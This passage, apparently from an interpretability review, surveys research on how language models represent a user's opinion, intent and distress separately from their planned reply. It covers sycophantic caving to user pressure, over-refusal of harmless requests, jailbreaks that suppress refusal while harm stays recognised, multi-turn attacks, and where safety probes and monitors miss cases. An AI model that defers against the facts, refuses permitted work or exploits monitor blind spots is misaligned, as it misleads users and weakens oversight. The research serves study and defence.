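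Opinion heads may not carry the answer. The researchers took a head's output from one trivia question and inserted it into an unrelated one, where the user had suggested a different answer. Inserting an answer retrieval head's output made the first question's wrong answer much more likely. Inserting an opinion head's output had about a fifth of that effect. This is consistent with opinion heads carrying a reference, such as "the option that the user named", which later layers have to look up in the conversation.

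In the running example, the last token would first receive a pointer to what the user said and only in later layers the 5 that the model is about to write. The pointer looks like part of a user-state representation, and the retrieved 5 is a response plan, although for only one token. The two appear at different layers and mostly depend on different heads, but they are not causally independent, because the user's opinion changes what the model retrieves. The swapped labels show that the answer can also change without any opinion from the user.

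Chen and colleagues didn't test whether a model with its opinion heads switched off still represents what the user believes. Asking the model "Which answer did I suggest?" would show this. If it correctly named 5 as the user's suggestion but still answered 6 to the original question, it would still represent the user's belief, and only the belief's influence on the reply would be gone.

### Pushback without an argument

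Suppose the model answers 6 and the user replies only, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", without proposing another answer such as 5. Llama gave way to this kind of pushback on 38.6% of the questions it could answer correctly, Mistral on 10.7% and Gemma on 0.8%, so there were too few cases in Gemma to study.

In Llama, only four of the ten most important early heads were the same for pushback as for a stated opinion. Some of the others worked against the sycophantic answer when the user named one, but towards a changed answer when the user only expressed doubt. Several of these heads strongly encoded the original, correct answer after the pushback. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress this answer, which leaves room for another. This is plausible, but the model had just written that answer, so a probe might also detect it in heads that only encode what the model said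 earlier.

A model can evidently abandon a right answer in more than one way. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 948 situations involving social pressure. It proposes three modes of sycophancy. A text classifier could tell their outputs apart only 57.8% of the time, but the activations separated them perfectly from layer 14 onwards. However, the modes were strongest on different inputs, so the perfect separation may reflect differences between the situations.

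### The user's belief or any claim

At least some of the machinery behind the early "opinion" signal works without anyone saying "I believe", so the signal may not concern the user. Chen and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on Llama's base model. Because a base model has no fixed convention for who "I" is, they replaced the opinion with a bare statement, "The answer is (B)." Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same as in the chat model given the same statement. Training the model as an assistant had more than doubled the early heads' effect but hardly changed the heads that retrieve answers.

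*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) makes this objection directly. The study gave the same false claims from different sources to two GPT-5.6 models and to Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. All the sources swayed the models, but experts, reference works and lookup tools swayed them far more than the user did. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user. The user still had some special influence, because an unsupported claim swayed the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

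The models also deferred about as much when told that only an independent grader would see the answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they agree to please the user. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct, so Opus's apparent resistance to sycophancy was partly a general tendency to keep its own answer.

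In two smaller models, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers and set them to zero. This made the models less sycophantic, but also less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers ran a separate search using only claims from such sources, they found about a third of the same weights, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with new examples. The two behaviours therefore depend on some of the same weights, and the rest may be specific to users.

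Changing the user's opinion while holding the answer fixed helps separate the opinion from the reply. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) did this with three models in *THESIS-MoE*. They presented each question with and without the user's opinion, and with a supplied answer that agreed or disagreed with it. Subtracting activations between versions with the same supplied answer gave them a direction for the opinion that didn't also reflect the choice of answer. Removing that direction at the token where the model answers eliminated 60% to 87% of the opinion's effect on the models' preferences. But the versions without an opinion also lack the words that expressed it, so the direction could represent any claim in the prompt, not specifically the user's opinion.

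A better control would be a prompt in which the user writes, "My brother believes 18 − 12 = 5, but I think it's 7." A representation of the user's belief should encode only 7, while a representation of claims in general should encode both numbers.

### Tracking who believes what

Researchers have mainly used stories to study how models keep different people's beliefs apart. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave an early demonstration with Mistral-7B. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. Many attention heads encoded whether a statement about the milk was true in the story. A smaller group in the middle layers encoded whether Noor believed the statement, with over 80% accuracy.

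Steering the model along a direction for "the character believes this, but it's false" raised accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 33% to 66%, but lowered accuracy on questions about true beliefs from 95% to 85%. Zhu and colleagues describe the two representations as the beliefs of others and of the model itself. The second label overstates the finding, since the probe measured what was true in the story rather than an opinion the model held.

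*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) found that models reading a story tie each character to an object and its state, then look that information up when a question requires it. If one character can see another in the story, the model uses a further lookup to update what the observer believes.

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) separate the content of a belief from its status as a belief. They gave models from three families sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A small set of directions held the colour. Directions found by changing the model's answers about Anna's belief also changed its answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of their full effect, so this "slot" doesn't determine whether a colour is believed or real.

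A different set of directions, at the last token of the question, determines whether the model answers with the believed or the real colour. The researchers took the component along these directions from a sentence about another object in another colour and inserted it into a question about the cup. The model's answer switched between the cup's believed and real colours every time, and was never the colour from the other sentence. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the component for beliefs reduced correct answers about Anna's belief from 96% to zero.

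Sycophancy might then be a failure of selection, in which the model answers a question about the world with the value that belongs to the user's belief. The pointer that Chen and colleagues found would fit this account, but nobody has shown that the mechanisms are the same. Steele and colleagues supplied both colours in the text, whereas a model has to work out the 6 itself, and none of their sentences were about the user's beliefs.

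### How much a multiple-choice answer says about a plan

A model given the opening "I believe the answer is (" has to produce a letter, so it can't reply "Close, but it's 6" or ask how the user got 5. The last layer always contains information about the next token, so finding the letter there is weak evidence that a model plans its replies. The trivia questions only partly answer this objection, because Chen and colleagues measured only the first token of each answer. Their design does test order well, since it shows an opinion affecting the last token before any answer is readable there, but it doesn't show that a model has decided to agree before it begins an ordinary reply.

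In models that reason before answering, the decision to agree with the user often seems to come later. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) studied four reasoning models in conversations where the user had a personal reason to favour a wrong answer. Probes at the last token of the prompt and at later tokens suggested that sycophancy builds up gradually during the reasoning and isn't settled by the prompt. Duszenko then had the models continue many times from each point in their reasoning to find sentences that made the wrong answer much more likely. In one conversation, a user whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami suggested tidal waves as the answer to a geology question. The model favoured the correct answer until the fifth sentence of its reasoning, which mentioned the village and leaned towards tidal waves.

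*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models leaned towards the user's answer before writing the first word, but that this lean changed as they reasoned. Reasoning usually made the final answer less sycophantic. When the user contradicted a correct answer, Qwen-2.5-7B deferred to the user 38.3% of the time without reasoning and 8.2% with it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 8.1% without reasoning to 17.2% with it. The initial lean therefore influences the final answer but is a poor predictor of it when a model reasons for several paragraphs.

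*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put reasoning models under pressure for eight turns. When the stronger reasoners failed, they most often reasoned correctly to the end and then gave the wrong letter in the short answer slot. In the running example, such a model would work out that 18 − 12 is 6 and still answer 5.

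## The user's intent and the decision to refuse

When a model refuses a dangerous request, the user usually means harm. But the user's intent, the request and the reply don't always match. An employee who plans to steal from the company might ask an innocent question, and a fraud investigator might ask one that sounds criminal. Models also refuse some harmless requests because they contain a word like "kill".

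| Message and reply | User means harm | Request is harmful | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee asks for help with embezzling, and the model refuses | yes | yes | yes |
| The same employee asks when the accounts office closes, and the model answers | yes | no | no |
| A fraud investigator asks how embezzlers hide their tracks, and the model explains | no | yes | no |
| A programmer asks how to kill a stuck process, and the model refuses | no | no | yes |

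Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, so a signal that matches one column on all four messages can't also match another.

The user's intent is part of the user's state, and a refusal can be part of a response plan. The harmfulness of a request is separate from both, because it depends on what the message asks for rather than on who sent it. Most research on refusals separates the request from the reply and leaves out the user.

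### The refusal direction and its ambiguity

Much of this research builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi and colleagues computed a direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests at the handoff token. Removing this direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

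Later researchers often used the same direction to measure how harmful a request was. But a chat model refuses most plainly harmful requests and accepts most harmless ones, so the direction, like the faulty distress probe, mixes two properties, in this case the harmfulness of the request and the model's decision to refuse.

### Four groups of requests

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two properties in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. They had noticed that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the user's message were missing. This suggested that the refusal sometimes forms at those tokens, after the model has processed the whole request. They therefore compared the last user token with the handoff token in models from the Llama and Qwen families.

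They sorted plainly worded requests into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and accepted, harmful but accepted, and harmless but refused. The two groups in which the model behaved as intended served as reference points. If c₁ is the average activation for refused harmful requests and c₂ the average for accepted harmless ones, a new activation x can be scored as

s = cos(x, c₁) − cos(x, c₂)

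A positive score means x is closer to the refused harmful requests. The other two groups show whether the score tracks harmfulness or refusal.

| Position | Harmful but accepted requests are closer to | Harmless but refused requests are closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Last user token | refused harmful requests | accepted harmless requests |
| Handoff token | accepted harmless requests | refused harmful requests |

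At the last user token, the activations cluster by harmfulness, whatever the model goes on to do, but at the handoff token they cluster by whether the model refuses. The researchers also checked the other template tokens and the tokens just before them. The last user token was the only position where both mismatched groups clustered by harmfulness in every model.

Zhao and colleagues point out a weakness in the result for the handoff token. The model may have accepted some harmful requests because it misjudged them as harmless, so the handoff token could still represent harmfulness, but incorrectly. The mismatched requests are also not a random sample, since a harmful request that a model accepts is probably milder or less explicit than one it refuses.

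The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the last user token and a refusal direction at the handoff token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. The harmfulness direction varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did.

### The reply inversion test

Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions do different things. The *reply inversion test* can distinguish them. In this test, the model reads what the user wants to do, followed by the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" It has to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The researchers' slides give the following pattern.

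| Request | Answer without steering | Answer after changing the harmfulness direction | Answer after adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model more likely to refuse in an ordinary conversation and more likely to answer "Certainly" in this test. A direction that only promoted certain words could hardly do both, so the harmfulness direction probably affects how the model judges the request. The second row is the best evidence that the refusal direction does not represent harmfulness. If it did, adding it to a harmful request should have strengthened the answer "Certainly", but the model answered "No".

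A reader of the researchers' forum post objected that "No" is an answer, not a refusal to answer. One of the researchers replied that "refusal" describes what the direction does, and that it seems to directly elicit words that express refusal. When the model isn't instructed to choose between two words, steering sometimes makes it decline to reply and sometimes makes it say something like "No". On this account, the refusal direction is a plan for the reply that may cover little more than how it opens.

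The usual refusal direction also doesn't seem to be a general signal for declining. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) studied questions that have no valid answer. The direction for responses that acknowledge this had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08 with the usual refusal direction.

An attempt to repeat the inversion test had mixed results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson added a harm direction to two newer models and flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a rerun on Llama that used a random direction of the same length as a control, the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them slightly towards "safe". The causal evidence from this replication therefore comes from Qwen alone.

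The inversion test also doesn't measure whether the model thinks the user means harm. The right answer for the fraud investigator is "Certainly", because an explanation of how embezzlers avoid detection could cause harm, whatever the investigator intends. Asking "Does this user mean harm?" in the same format would come closer to measuring intent.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the clustering into a classifier called *Latent Guard*. It labels a request as harmful if the activation at the last user token is closer to the harmful cluster than to the harmless one. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, on several kinds of *jailbreak* (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). The two were about equally accurate overall. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time using Qwen2's activations,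 and Llama Guard 17.8%. Latent Guard was also especially good at recognising harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

These results fit the idea that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. The harmfulness signal also stayed largely the same after the researchers trained models to accept harmful requests, so a classifier that reads this signal could still detect such requests after the model stops refusing them.

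Latent Guard may still depend on superficial features. The forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns that such directions can pick up on vocabulary or sentence structure, so high scores on requests similar to the training examples can be misleading. Even a perfect version would classify requests rather than people, so it would flag the investigator's question and pass the thief's question about office hours.

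### From recognising harm to refusing

The effect of training a model to be an assistant gives further reason to think that recognizing harm and refusing are distinct. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared 18 text predictors with the assistants developers made from them. The main change was in the feed-forward layers, which contributed more to refusal in every assistant than in its text predictor. The last quarter of the network supplied a median of 23% of that contribution before the training and 64% after it. The study concludes that this training mainly strengthens the step that produces a refusal, rather than the recognition of harm.

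Reblitz-Richardson found a similar contrast in OLMo-3, whose developers have released versions from many stages of training. By the end of the first training phase, directions for moral content were almost fully formed, but the refusal direction hardly existed. The closest equivalent in the base model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the final model's refusal direction, even though estimates of each direction from separate halves of the data agreed almost perfectly.

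A model can also represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that can skip some of their layers, a probe at the last token of the input detected harmful requests at layer 16 with an AUROC of 0.946. In one example, whether the model refused then depended on whether it ran layer 20. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found in two models that a compliant Assistant persona can also keep a refusal from being expressed after the model has computed it.

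A count of refusals can't show why a model accepted a harmful request. As *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out, the model may have failed to recognise the harm, which calls for better training data, or it may have recognised the harm but not acted on it, which calls for a repair to the step from recognising harm to refusing.

### The narrow channel at the handoff token

The low cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is weaker evidence than it looks, because of where researchers measure them. Activations at the handoff token turn out to vary in relatively few ways. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the *participation ratio*. If λᵢ is the variance of the activations along their i-th principal axis, then

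PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one axis and k if it is spread evenly over k axes. At the handoff token, it was 14.7 in OLMo-3-7B, 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B. At the message tokens, it was above 33 in the three models for which Reblitz-Richardson reports it. The decision to refuse therefore has to pass through a channel with only 8 to 15 effective dimensions.

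Some standard measurements don't work with so few effective dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson built a three-dimensional *moral subspace* from texts with and without moral content, and wanted to know how much of the refusal direction lies inside it. With 14.7 effective dimensions, even a random direction should have about √(3/14.7), or 45%, of its length inside any three-dimensional subspace. Directions known to represent moral content scored between 40% and 47% at the handoff token of OLMo-3, no better than random ones, so a low score there can't show that moral content is absent.

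Moral content is thus measurable at the tokens of the message, while the refusal direction is defined only at the handoff token. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the architecture favours a right angle between the directions for a message's content and the model's decision, so finding one is unsurprising. The same caution applies to the cosine of 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2, because they also come from different positions. The evidence that they are separate has to come from the mismatched requests and the inversion test, not from the angle.

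Directions measured at the same token are easier to compare. At the handoff token of OLMo-3, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.10 with a direction for moral approval or disapproval. This shows only that no link was detectable, though Reblitz-Richardson reads it as active separation. In this channel, 95% of random pairs have a cosine below 0.41, and if their cosines are roughly normally distributed, more than a third of random pairs would be at least as close to a right angle as this pair.

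### Which information the refusal depends on

Patching experiments on OLMo-3 gave more direct evidence. Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of *request twins*, which have similar wording but opposite moral status. One twin might be a request for help embezzling an employer's funds, and the other a request for help managing them honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one twin to the other along only a chosen number of moral directions, then measured how much of the full patching effect this reproduced on both the refusal direction and the direction for moral judgement.

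| Moral directions patched | Share of the effect on refusal | Share of the effect on moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Patching more moral content kept increasing the effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Patching the harm direction alone reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend mainly on a signal that the request is harmful, and little on whatever else the model represents about right and wrong.

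This conclusion rests on one model and a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for one estimate of the gap between judgement and refusal ran from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The experiment also measured movement along the refusal direction rather than actual refusals, which are rare in OLMo-3. In a related test, OLMo-3 refused even the most harmful requests only about 17% of the time.

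Looser checks on other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, broad moral content reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal, while the harm direction alone reproduced only 0.59. The result for Qwen was unclear. For GPT-OSS-20B there was only a correlation with harm. In a model like this, the decision also isn't final at the first handoff token, because it can change during reasoning. When Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with an argument that a request was harmful, the model refused all seven of the benign requests tested. Arguments that a request was harmless reversed some of its refusals.

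The related test that produced the 17% figure was meant to vary the severity of the user's intent. It used five requests about money, ranging from "Help me set a monthly budget for my paycheck" to help with laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale. But each step changes the request as well as the intent. Separating the two would require the same request from people with different purposes. For example, a bank's compliance officer and someone with cash to hide could both ask how launderers disguise payments.

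### Training the two directions to move together

If a model can represent a request as harmful and still accept it, one remedy is to tie its harmfulness and refusal signals together. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *HARC* through further training. They first measured the directions for both signals in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the cosine similarity between them peaked around layer 12 and fell in the late layers. They then examined three kinds of successful jailbreaks. One lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal active, one did the reverse, and one lowered both.

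In some jailbreaks, the model complied even though the refusal signal stayed active, which is hard to reconcile with the usual interpretation that this signal represents the decision to refuse. A likely reason is that Chua and colleagues computed both directions from the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests, one at the last user token and one at the handoff token. Their refusal direction may therefore still contain information about the request, as Arditi and colleagues' did.

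HARC adds a penalty during training whenever either signal is too weak on a harmful request. If p_harm is the cosine of the activation at the last user token with the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine at the handoff token with the refusal direction, the penalty is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is the minimum that each signal should reach. On harmless requests, the penalty applies whenever either signal is above zero. The researchers used the same kind of penalty on the first 32 tokens of the reply, because the model sometimes represented its own output as harmful after failing to recognise the request. They also trained the model on examples of refusals and penalised changes to its replies to harmless requests.

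The table compares HARC with the original models and with ordinary training on the same examples. It reports refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model and training | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Average capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 0.647 |
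| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 0.670 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary training | 25.7% | 33.9% | 0.630 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 0.717 |

After HARC, the cosine between the two directions was much higher in the trained layers and stayed high in the layers after them. The models became harder to jailbreak and also refused fewer harmless requests, which is unusual for safety training. The coupling may not explain all of the improvement. HARC also penalized changes to replies to harmless requests, which ordinary training did not, and that penalty alone might have prevented many needless refusals.

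HARC was least effective against requests disguised as computer code. These produced hardly any harmfulness signal in the original models, so the training had little signal to link to refusal.

The separation between harmfulness and refusal evidently depends on how developers train a model. The two signals would be harder to study independently in a HARC model, because its training removes the mismatched cases by design.

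### Harm that builds up over a conversation

A user can also spread a harmful goal over several messages that look innocent on their own. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied such conversations in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They generated the conversations with three automated methods and compared them with harmless conversations on matched topics.

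The harmful conversations became easier to distinguish as they went on, mainly in the middle and late layers. The signal was strongest when the models had the full conversation, and generally weaker when they had only the latest message or when the researchers merged the whole conversation into one message. The models must therefore have combined information from several turns, as they would need to do to infer a user's purpose.

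The signal could also come from the topic becoming more explicit, as Husieva and Alvarez suggest. Directions from the three methods had low to moderate cosine similarities with one another and transferred unevenly, so each may partly represent the style of the program that wrote the messages. A conversation in which a novelist gradually asks for the same details would help test whether the models had inferred a purpose.

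The harmfulness directions were only weakly aligned with a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones. The researchers used this second direction as a stand-in for refusal, though an attack can fail for other reasons, such as an evasive or confused reply. They made no interventions, so the study doesn't show whether the harmfulness signal affected the replies.

### Distilling what a model infers about its user

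*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies intent as a property of the user. Like the decoders described earlier, its method targets what the model assumes about the user. It looks for the smallest set of numbers that can carry those inferences from one run to another.

The researchers defined 13 attributes, including gender, income, emotional state, trust in AI and whether the user's intent is benign or adversarial. After each conversation, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user and recorded the probability of each answer. They varied the wording and the order of the options, then averaged the results.

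Next, they ran two frozen copies of the model. The "teacher" received the conversation, and the "student" received only a question about the user. If h is the teacher's activation at the last token of the conversation, a trained matrix A compresses it to 128 numbers:

v = Ah

A second trained matrix, B, writes these numbers into the student's activation:

h′ = h_student + Bv

The researchers trained only A and B until the student's answers resembled those the model gives after the full conversation. The student never receives the conversation, so any information about the user that affects its answers has to come through v.

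Compressing the activation lost little information. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes on v predicted the model's answers almost as well as probes on the full activation, with average F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.70 (F1 combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and 1 is perfect). Steering through v changed the model's answer about a chosen attribute in 78% of cases, compared with 21% for the same procedure on the full activation and 13% for a random direction. However, steering through v also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes.

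### Stated traits and inferred ones

Holmov and colleagues also tested the kind of probe that Neplenbroek and colleagues had trained on users who state a trait. They put a sentence such as "I don't have much money" before an unrelated task and trained probes to read the trait. These probes had F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99 on new examples of the same kind, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would give about 0.34. Probes trained on the natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on that kind of conversation and 0.58 to 0.72 on the stated traits.

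The researchers conclude that a stated trait and an inferred one can have quite different representations. They may be right, but the two tests also use different labels. The correct answer in the artificial examples is the trait the user stated, while in the natural conversations it is whatever the model answers when asked. A probe that detected the user's real traits would therefore be marked wrong in the natural conversations whenever the model was wrong. Long conversations also differ from a single sentence and a task in many ways besides how they reveal the user's traits. Still, the drop in accuracy is large enough to make accuracy on stated traits a poor guide to how a probe will perform in real use.

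### One axis for suspicious users

Four of the attributes have nearly the same direction. The vectors for moving from adversarial to benign intent, from sceptical to trusting, from intolerant to tolerant of errors, and from hostile to conversational had an average cosine similarity of 0.91. Holmov and colleagues propose that the models use this shared direction to classify users and adjust how cautiously to respond.

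Researchers measured where 390 prompts fell along the intent direction in Llama-3.1-8B. A prompt's position predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.94 and an accuracy of 88%. They then edited the intent the model had inferred while keeping a set of harmful requests unchanged. When the edit made the user appear benign, the refusal rate fell from 98% to 62%.

Some of that fall would have happened with any edit of the same size. Edits along random directions lowered the rate to 87%, as did changing the user's inferred gender. The effect specific to the intent direction is therefore about 25 percentage points rather than 36, which is still substantial and shows that the direction carries something that affects refusals in Llama.

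It is less clear whether that something is the user's intent. A user can be sceptical of AI or impatient with errors without meaning any harm, so a cosine of 0.91 suggests a broader property. The training data may be partly responsible. About 27,000 of the texts were ordinary conversations and about 31,000 were adversarial prompts from a collection used in safety research. A direction that only distinguished the two collections would separate all four attributes.

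The request is also often the only evidence of what a user intends. If someone writes a single message asking for help with a crime, a model that represents only the harmfulness of the request can correctly answer that the user is adversarial. The 390 prompts don't solve this problem, because the requests differ from one another. The researchers didn't compare the axis with the harmfulness direction or try to predict the refusals from the text alone.

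### Does the intent axis already contain the refusal?

Holmov and colleagues read the axis at the last token of the conversation, where the model may already be preparing its reply. If the model is about to refuse, that plan could help it answer the question about intent, since the users it refuses are usually those it would label adversarial. Training would then have preserved the plan in v, and the "intent" axis would partly represent a planned refusal.

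Neither main result rules out that the direction contains the decision to refuse, since such a direction would also predict refusals well, and changing it would change them. The requests used for the edit make this reading slightly more likely. Knowing that a user means well should matter most for ambiguous requests like the fraud investigator's, but the edit changed replies to requests designed to be harmful no matter who sent them.

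The layer also matters, because *SafeDepth* suggests that a danger signal can be readable before the refusal is settled. When the researchers copied the layer-16 state from a harmful request into a benign one, the model began with something like a refusal but then carried on with the benign task. A signal at that depth can influence a refusal without being the final decision, though it could still be a partly formed plan.

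The four messages at the start of this section offer a better test. An axis for intent should read high for the would-be thief who asks about office hours and low for the programmer whose harmless question the model refuses. An axis for refusal should give the opposite readings. An axis for harmful requests should read high for the investigator and low for the thief's question about office hours. The thief's question is a fair test only if the model has some evidence of the plan, such as an earlier remark in the same conversation.

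Using an arbitrary rule to change the reply would isolate the refusal even more cleanly. A system prompt could tell the model to decline every question about tax, and an obviously well-meaning user could then ask when a tax return is due. The rule changes the reply but not the user or the question. If the reading moves towards "adversarial" when the rule is in force, the axis partly represents the refusal.

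To test causation, researchers could run the reverse experiment, adding the refusal direction while the model processes a harmless request and then checking both the position on the intent axis and the model's answers about the user. If the model refuses but still describes the user as benign, its estimate of the user doesn't depend on the planned reply. Researchers could also repeat Holmov and colleagues' edit after removing any component along the harmfulness and refusal directions. If the edit still reduced refusals, that would be much stronger evidence that Llama's refusals depend on who seems to be asking as well as what they ask for.

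## What this means for monitoring

Confusing the user's state with the model's planned reply leads to two errors in monitoring. If a monitor meant to detect the user's distress instead measures whether the model plans a caring reply, its signal is weakest when the planned reply is not caring. A monitor meant to detect harmful output raises false alarms when the model properly refuses a harmful request, if it measures the request instead of the planned reply.

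### Counting the users a faulty probe misses

Suppose a chat service handles 100,000 conversations, 2,000 of them with distressed users. The model is about to reply with care to 1,900 of these users and without concern to the other 100. Of the 98,000 users who aren't distressed, 5% get a caring reply, perhaps because they mention a funeral in passing. The service's distress probe has the same fault as the one in the earlier worked example. It is right 99% of the time when the reply matches the user's state and 55% of the time when it doesn't.

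| User | Coming reply | Conversations | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | caring | 1,900 | 1,881 | 19 |
| Distressed | unconcerned | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| Not distressed | plain | 93,100 | 931 | 92,169 |
| Not distressed | caring | 4,900 | 2,205 | 2,695 |

The probe catches 1,936 of the 2,000 distressed users (96.8%), misses 64 and raises 3,136 false alarms. It misses 45 of the 100 distressed users who are about to get an unconcerned reply and 19 of the 1,900 who are about to get a caring one, so it is 45 times as likely to miss a distressed user when the planned reply is unconcerned. Most of the false alarms also match the planned reply, since 2,205 of them are for calm users who are about to get a caring one.

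A service could easily overlook the probe's misses. If it checked the probe on 200 random conversations with distressed users, only about 10 would have an unconcerned reply, and the probe would miss four or five of those.

A probe from a crossed design, with 95% accuracy in every row, would catch 95 of the 100 neglected users instead of 55. Its totals would look worse, with 100 distressed users missed and 4,900 false alarms, but the extra misses would all be users already getting a caring reply. The original probe would do worse if the reply left a stronger trace in the activations. With the earlier variant's 2% accuracy on mismatched conversations, it would catch 2 of the 100 neglected users and still detect about 95% of distressed users overall.

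### Alarms about proper refusals

The opposite confusion affects monitors of harmful output. Suppose 1,000 users ask for help with a crime, and the model refuses 950 of them. A monitor that perfectly detects harmful requests will raise 1,000 alarms. If the service treats these as alarms about replies, 950 are false. The monitor will also miss harmful replies to innocent requests, such as a dangerous dose given to someone who asked for a safe one.

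The alarm count would also be a poor measure of the model's safety. It would stay the same if developers trained the model to refuse the remaining 50 requests, and it would double if twice as many people made such requests.

The same 1,000 alarms are correct if the service wants to find people who ask for help with crimes. Latent Guard, for example, is designed to classify requests. The service needs to decide what an alarm means before it trains and tests the monitor. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) proposes settling this in advance, along with when the monitor takes its reading, what counts as one case and which text-based method the monitor has to beat.

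### What deployed monitors read

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests whose answers would help someone carry out a cyberattack. The probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and cover only the input, so flagging such a request is correct even if Gemini refuses it. The paper leaves probes of the output to future work. Its findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini.

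Anthropic's monitoring system for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses a linear probe to score the prompt and then the reply as Claude writes it. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The researchers ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

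The training method makes this probe more a detector of harm in the text so far than a detector of plans. Each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but two exchanges with different labels may share the same harmless opening. Ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token t by

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

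where z_t is the probe's smoothed score at that token, the sum runs over all token positions s, and τ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. A low score on the opening then costs almost nothing, even if the exchange later becomes harmful. The probe has little incentive to predict a harmful reply in advance, and it doesn't need to, because it keeps reading as the reply appears. But since the label covers the whole exchange, a high score doesn't show how much of it comes from the request and how much from the reply.

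The closest thing to a monitor for the user's circumstances is a research system. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language model used as a monitor caught 55%. A conversation can be high-stakes without the user being distressed, as when someone calmly asks about chest pains.

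### Choosing the tokens

A monitor meant to track the user should read the user's own tokens and stop before the template tokens that open the reply. This reduces the influence of the planned reply but doesn't remove it. In longer conversations, the monitor should also skip the Assistant's earlier turns. Otherwise a probe's distress score could reflect the sympathy the model has already expressed, and a distressed user whom the model had neglected from the start would get a low score.

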